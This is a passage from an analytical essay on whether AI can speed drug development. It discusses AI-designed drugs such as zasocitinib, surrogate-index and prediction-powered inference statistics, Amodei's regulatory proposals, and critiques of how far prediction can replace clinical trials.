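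How much AI contributed to zasocitinib is less clear. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning together with physics-based simulations, which use the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule, but weaker evidence that machine learning can.

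Other drugs that are furthest along in testing also rely on familiar biology. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that patients would need only every six months. Like an antibody already on the market, it blocks the inflammatory protein TSLP. The company is testing it in two phase III trials with about 1,600 patients in total, and expects the main results in late 2028 or early 2029.

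In September 2026, China conditionally approved the COVID-19 drug mprosevir, which Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* calls the country's first AI-assisted innovative drug. Researchers screened a library of 49 billion compounds, and an AI model narrowed more than 100 promising ones to nine, six of which showed superior activity in laboratory tests. The team then spent two years improving its chosen molecule and testing it in mice and in clinical trials. Global Times reports that AI played a key role in that work too. By November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AIAIAI.FYI's tracker counts as AI-discovered.

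### Better molecules or better targets?

ProMarket argues that drugs fail because either the molecule or the biological hypothesis behind it is wrong, and that AI "has largely conquered the first while barely touching the second". The phase I rate and zasocitinib's better results than Sotyktu fit the view that computers have improved molecules more than the choice of targets. This is also unsurprising, because a model can learn how molecules bind, dissolve and break down from millions of quick measurements, while researchers learn whether a target matters only at the end of a slow trial in patients.

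"Largely conquered" is too strong, though. Schrödinger, whose modelling software helped Nimbus design zasocitinib, stopped developing its own cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in phase I. The high phase I success rate could also partly reflect companies choosing safer targets, testing existing drugs and being eager to move drugs on to the next phase.

The claim that AI has barely improved the choice of targets is also hard to establish. Among the drugs above, AI chose an unproven target or use for rentosertib, REC-994, BEN-2293 and VRG50635, and only rentosertib is still progressing. But most drugs with unproven targets fail. If each of the four had the ordinary 28% chance of passing phase II, at least three would fail about 70% of the time. Four well-known cases can't show whether AI chooses targets better or worse than people do. For a fair comparison,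 researchers would have to match AI-chosen targets with equally novel ones that people chose for the same diseases.

The drugs with results also came from older AI. Nimbus, for example, identified zasocitinib in 2020. Newer systems may choose targets better, but the drugs they design are only starting to reach patients. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of the team behind the protein-structure model AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not yet given a drug to a patient by July. Even if its first drug enters trials at the end of 2026 as planned, finding out whether it works will probably take years.

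## Can better prediction improve the proxies themselves?

Companies have mostly used AI with existing proxies to search for drugs. A capable predictor might achieve more by improving the proxies. It could combine several weak ones, identify where each is reliable, find new markers in old trial data or help to design new laboratory tests. Some of this has already worked, but the gains depend heavily on how many finished human trials researchers can learn from.

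### Weighting several proxies together

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to combine short-term measurements into one forecast of a long-term outcome. Suppose researchers want to know how a drug affects ten-year survival but have only one year of trial data. They first use an older dataset that includes both the one-year measurements and ten-year survival to fit a formula that predicts survival from the measurements. They then apply the formula to everyone in the new trial. The difference in average predicted survival between the drug and placebo groups is the estimate of the drug's long-term effect.

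Athey and colleagues tried this on a job training programme in California. Using data from the first six quarters, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

The method needs three assumptions, according to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026). The first is that no hidden factor influences who gets the treatment, which randomisation ensures. The second is that the short-term measurements capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, which is Prentice's hardest criterion. The third is that the measurements predict the outcome the same way in the old data and the new trial. Adding measurements makes the second assumption more plausible, because a new measurement may detect an effect that the others miss. But an index built from cholesterol, blood pressure and weight would still miss a drug's damage to the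 liver.

In *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang tested the method on nine randomised trials in development economics. They compared each programme's long-term effect, as estimated from short-term data, with the effect researchers had measured. Their forum post on the paper reports that the method underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. This would happen if the short-term measurements missed part of the benefit.

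The largest tests come from technology companies. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict effects after 63 days. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. As with other kinds of concordance, a high rate is less impressive if most changes have little effect. The index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that clearly helped after 63 days. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix also built a weighted combination of metrics from past experiments, compared it with its old proxy on 123 of those experiments, and adopted it.

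Medicine rarely has that many comparable experiments. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2025) used six trials of COVID-19 vaccines in people with no previous infection, counting two stages of one trial separately. They built an index that predicts each person's risk of illness from antibody level, age, sex, weight category and other risk factors, and checked how well a vaccine's effect on the index predicted its effect on illness.

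For the best antibody measure, the trial-level correlation was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.91) using antibodies alone and 0.88 (0.34 to 0.95) using the index. The intervals overlap so much that the improvement could easily be due to chance. A more flexible machine-learning method reached 0.87, no better than the standard regression.

Stijven and Gilbert also asked what would make the result more certain. When they cut the variances of the estimates within each trial to a quarter, the interval for the index narrowed only slightly, running from 0.43 to 0.93. When they copied each trial four times to imitate having 24 trials, it ran from 0.78 to 0.93. The comparison suggests that learning a good surrogate takes many trials, not just many patients, although real new trials would vary more than copies do.

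### Learning where to trust a proxy

A predictor could also learn when a proxy's results apply to people. In toxicity tests, for example, some animal findings are much more informative than others. Stomach inflammation in rats is one of the informative ones, because it predicts vomiting in people. A predictor that learned many such patterns could act on the informative findings and ignore the rest, without needing different animals.

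Statisticians have developed general methods for finding where proxies and predictions are reliable. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes how to score a proxy's reliability and find the groups of users for whom it fails. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) shows that using predictions only where they help can give better estimates than using all of them. But researchers need true outcomes from each group to know where the predictions help. If they have results in people for 100 drugs, split evenly among 20 diseases, they have only five drugs per disease. A correlation of 0.6 among five drugs has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.97, so they could not tell a good proxy from a useless one.

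New kinds of treatment are even harder because they have no past results. Technology firms have the same problem. Participants in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, warned that simple surrogates may work poorly for new products or radical changes.

### Finding new markers and designing new tests

Researchers validated hip bone density as a proxy for fractures using data from old trials, without running new ones. An AI could search such data for markers nobody has considered, but a wide search will also find false ones. If it tests 1,000 useless markers, unrelated to one another, across 15 trials, the best will typically have a trial-level correlation of about 0.75 with the clinical endpoint by chance alone. That is an R² of about 0.56, slightly higher than the figure for bone density and fractures outside the spine. With 100 trials, the best correlation would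 be only about 0.3.

Bone density is a more credible marker than one an AI finds by searching old trials, because researchers had a biological reason to choose bone density in advance. Researchers would need to check the AI's marker in trials the AI hadn't seen.

A better laboratory test may help more than a better formula. In the vaccine trials, the standard test measured how well antibodies neutralised a reference strain of the virus, but participants were exposed to other strains. Stijven and Gilbert estimated the results of a test against the local strains. Using these estimates raised the trial-level correlation for antibodies alone from 0.47 to 0.77, while applying the index to the original test raised it only to 0.56. Six trials are too few to show which improvement is larger, but the comparison fits the history of hepatitis C, where progress came from a new test, the replicon.

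An AI might suggest many improvements of this kind, but researchers would still have to compare each new test with results in people. This comparison can be quick when they already have drugs with known effects. They had such drugs for the liver chip and tested it in 20 weeks. They have none for an Alzheimer's mechanism that nobody has yet treated.

### Prediction-powered inference

Even an imperfect predictor can reduce the number of true outcomes that researchers need. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine cheap predictions for many cases with true outcomes for a few. To estimate an average, researchers calculate

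average prediction for the many + average of (true outcome − prediction) for the few

The second part measures the model's error and corrects for it. In an invented example, researchers want to know how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, and a model predicts each patient's loss from a scan. The average prediction for 10,000 patients is 180 mL. For another 200 patients, chosen at random, the model predicts an average loss of 170 mL, but the researchers measure an average of 200 mL. The model's predictions are 30 mL too low on average, so the corrected estimate is 210 mL. If true losses have a standard deviation of 250 mL and a correlation of 0.8 with the predictions, the 95% margin of error is about 21 mL, compared with 35 mL using the 200 measurements alone.

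*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that bad predictions make the method's estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided the model made them independently of the data being analysed. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the original method, adjusts how much weight the predictions get, so useless ones get almost none.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when predictions are plentiful and optimally weighted, n true outcomes are about as informative as n/(1 − r²) true outcomes without predictions. Here r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes among patients.

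| r | Value of 100 true outcomes | True outcomes needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 133 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 190 |

A moderately good predictor therefore does fairly little to reduce the number of true outcomes researchers must measure. Chen and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit on the saving when researchers are estimating an average, so the main way to save more is to make better predictions. The benefit also shrinks when there are fewer predictions. With 100 true outcomes and only 100 extra predictions, an r of 0.9 makes the data about as informative as 170 true outcomes alone.

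The method helps least with rare outcomes. Suppose a test predicts strokes with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half of patients have a stroke, the correlation between predictions and outcomes (r) is 0.6, and 100 true outcomes combined with predictions are as informative as 156 true outcomes alone. If only 5% have a stroke, r falls to 0.31 and the same 100 are as informative as 111.

In a five-year trial with an r of 0.7, researchers could follow about half as many patients to the end, but they would still wait five years for those patients' outcomes. They would also have to enrol extra patients in both the drug and placebo groups to supply the predictions. They can't take the true outcomes from an older drug's trial, because the model's errors may differ for the new drug. If a trial is slow only because events are rare, needing fewer events could let it finish sooner, but predictions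 also help least in such trials.

Prediction-powered inference saves time when the outcomes already exist but are expensive to measure. Chen and colleagues' examples are of this kind, such as having doctors classify images of skin lesions. Researchers could use the method the same way on stored scans from finished trials.

### Does a better drug make for a faster trial?

The argument for replacing slow experiments assumes that they limit how fast medicine advances and that a capable agent can find faster substitutes that give the same results. Amodei suggested another way to save time when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that clinical trials might take about a year as AI designs better drugs. Teslo, who co-founded a campaign for faster trials, replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. However confident researchers are in a drug, they still have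 to recruit patients and wait for benefits and side effects to appear.

She is right about the waiting, but the two are not completely separate. If a drug raises five-year survival from 15% to 20%, researchers need about 900 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but only about 15 per group if it raises survival to 60%. A smaller trial takes less time to recruit, and in a disease that kills within months, researchers would see such a large benefit well before five years.

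This helps much less with slow diseases. A drug that prevents dementia 15 years later may show nothing in its first year, even if it works perfectly. A small trial is also a poor test of safety. A serious side effect that occurs in 1% of patients has an 86% chance of not appearing in a trial of 15 people. And no one has yet shown that AI-designed drugs usually have larger effects than other drugs.

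### Amodei's proposals for regulators

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) argues for faster trials. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, with larger effects and fewer safety problems. He says the larger effects will allow smaller trials and easier use of accelerated approval. He also expects AI simulation or analysis to replace many slow and expensive steps soon. He asks regulators to set standards now for accepting these methods, so that companies can use them as soon as they work.

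His list of possible uses covers steps that take very different amounts of time. Models of how the body handles a drug, predictions of toxicity and better choices of dose could save money and animals, but none shows whether a drug prevents strokes or dementia. Synthetic control arms, which use data on other patients in place of some or all of a placebo group, would let trials recruit fewer patients. They would not shorten follow-up of the treated patients, and they would lose some of the protection of randomisation.

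Only two of his suggestions, validating biomarkers and developing surrogate endpoints, could remove a wait of many years. He considers surrogates particularly important for ageing and neurodegeneration, but researchers in these fields have few effective treatments they can use to validate a surrogate.

Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume most drugs don't work and many are unsafe. That assumption has been accurate so far, since only about 7% of drugs that enter phase I win approval. His request for standards is reasonable even if his forecast is wrong, because a method must meet them before it can replace a trial. His request that regulators avoid "excessive skepticism" towards drugs that seem to work very well is riskier, because NXY-059 and many other drugs looked very good before failing in their main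 trials.

### Where would the training data come from?

Teslo also points out that most AI models for drug development are trained mainly on data from cells and animals. To predict results in people with near certainty, they would need much more data from people, which researchers have to collect in trials. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, describes the same problem with biomarkers. AI could help validate markers that make trials faster, but it would have to learn from trials that run at today's speed.

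Finished trials can validate a marker for later drugs, as they did for bone density. This isn't yet possible where long trials are rare or every drug has failed. If no treatment has changed the outcome, researchers can't learn which changes in a marker go with a benefit.

Predictive models also have few well-labelled failures to learn from, since companies rarely test a drug in people once it has failed in a proxy. When a company abandons a drug during trials, the reason is often unclear. If the training data labelled every abandoned drug as ineffective, that label would be unfounded for any that companies dropped only to save money.

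A model can also predict trial results with high accuracy without being useful. If 28% of phase II trials succeed, a model that always predicted failure would be right 72% of the time. Developers would have to show that their model is more accurate than that on trials that finish after its training ends, and that it identifies the minority of trials that succeed.

Archives might supply some of the missing data. Transformer quotes the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who says the industry has a lot of data but doesn't know how to clean and categorise it, or even whether it can. AI could make it much cheaper to read old notebooks and match incompatible files, but it can't recover measurements nobody took. The bone density researchers also had to persuade companies to share their data.

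### Could a far more capable system do without new data?

An article in Transformer argues that nobody can simulate the course of a disease that researchers have never fully recorded in a living body. It is responding to people who think even Amodei underestimates AI. By its summary, they believe billions of superintelligent systems would design better experiments, find patterns in forgotten datasets and simulate whatever they couldn't measure. Meteorologists can describe the atmosphere with equations, but biologists don't have a comparable set of rules for the body. Even AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had spent decades working out.

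This reply is persuasive about current systems but doesn't prove that the limit is permanent. People have missed things in data they already had, as cancer researchers did with tumour growth rates. Nobody knows how many other useful predictions existing data could support.

However, intelligence can't help if the existing data are consistent with both success and failure, as the genetic data on Lp(a) were before the HORIZON trial. Even a superhuman system would have needed other data or a quicker experiment to predict which would occur.

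Better experiments are therefore the more promising part of the objection. But some outcomes are hard to measure at scale, even with many robots. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that researchers can't practically scale up measurements of how long primates live.

### Would more small trials in people help?

If models lack human data, one solution is to collect more of it early. *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (Teslo, 2026) argues that small trials should help researchers find a good drug as well as test a finished one. Its main example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's T cells, modify them to attack cancer and return them to the blood.

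The first modified T cells killed cancer cells very well in a dish but gave patients no lasting benefit. Researchers tracked the cells by counting copies of their added DNA, in trials that usually had fewer than ten participants. The cells entered the blood and could recognise cancer, but they soon disappeared. Immunologists already knew that T cells need a second signal to stay active, so researchers added one. In a study published in 2011, the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and survived for months. A later trial in children and young adults with relapsed leukaemia produced complete remission in 82% of patients, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2017.

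Each small trial gave a result that experiments in a dish could not, and researchers used it to improve the therapy. Critics say that easier trials would encourage companies to gamble, testing more bad drugs on patients instead of designing better ones. Teslo replies that what researchers learn from one trial can raise the next drug's chance of success. The CAR-T example supports her argument, but it is one famous success, and she doesn't count the small trials that taught researchers nothing or misled them. CAR-T was also a favourable case because researchers could count the living cells that made up the drug and see within weeks whether the cancer had gone.

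Small trials are much better at showing what a drug does in the body than at showing whether it helps. If five of ten patients respond, the 95% confidence interval for the true response rate runs from about 19% to 81%. A model could combine many such trials, and Stijven and Gilbert's results suggest more trials are especially valuable for linking a marker to an outcome. But the trials they used each had hundreds or thousands of participants and recorded who fell ill. A hundred month-long studies of ten people each would give a model plenty of data on markers but almost none on heart attacks or dementia.

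Teslo recommends rules like Australia's to make early trials easier. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and researchers only notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trials. She says Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast as US sites, but her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. The TGN1412 and fialuridine disasters both happened in small early trials, so a faster system would still need careful review of unfamiliar drugs. Teslo would make notification the default for most conventional drugs but keep the FDA's power to intervene in high-risk cases, such as new gene therapies.

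The trials would be more useful as training data if researchers measured the same things in each, published the failures and kept following participants after treatment ended. Long follow-up would eventually supply some of the data on slow outcomes that models lack, though it would be hard to tell what the first drug did in patients who went on to other treatments.
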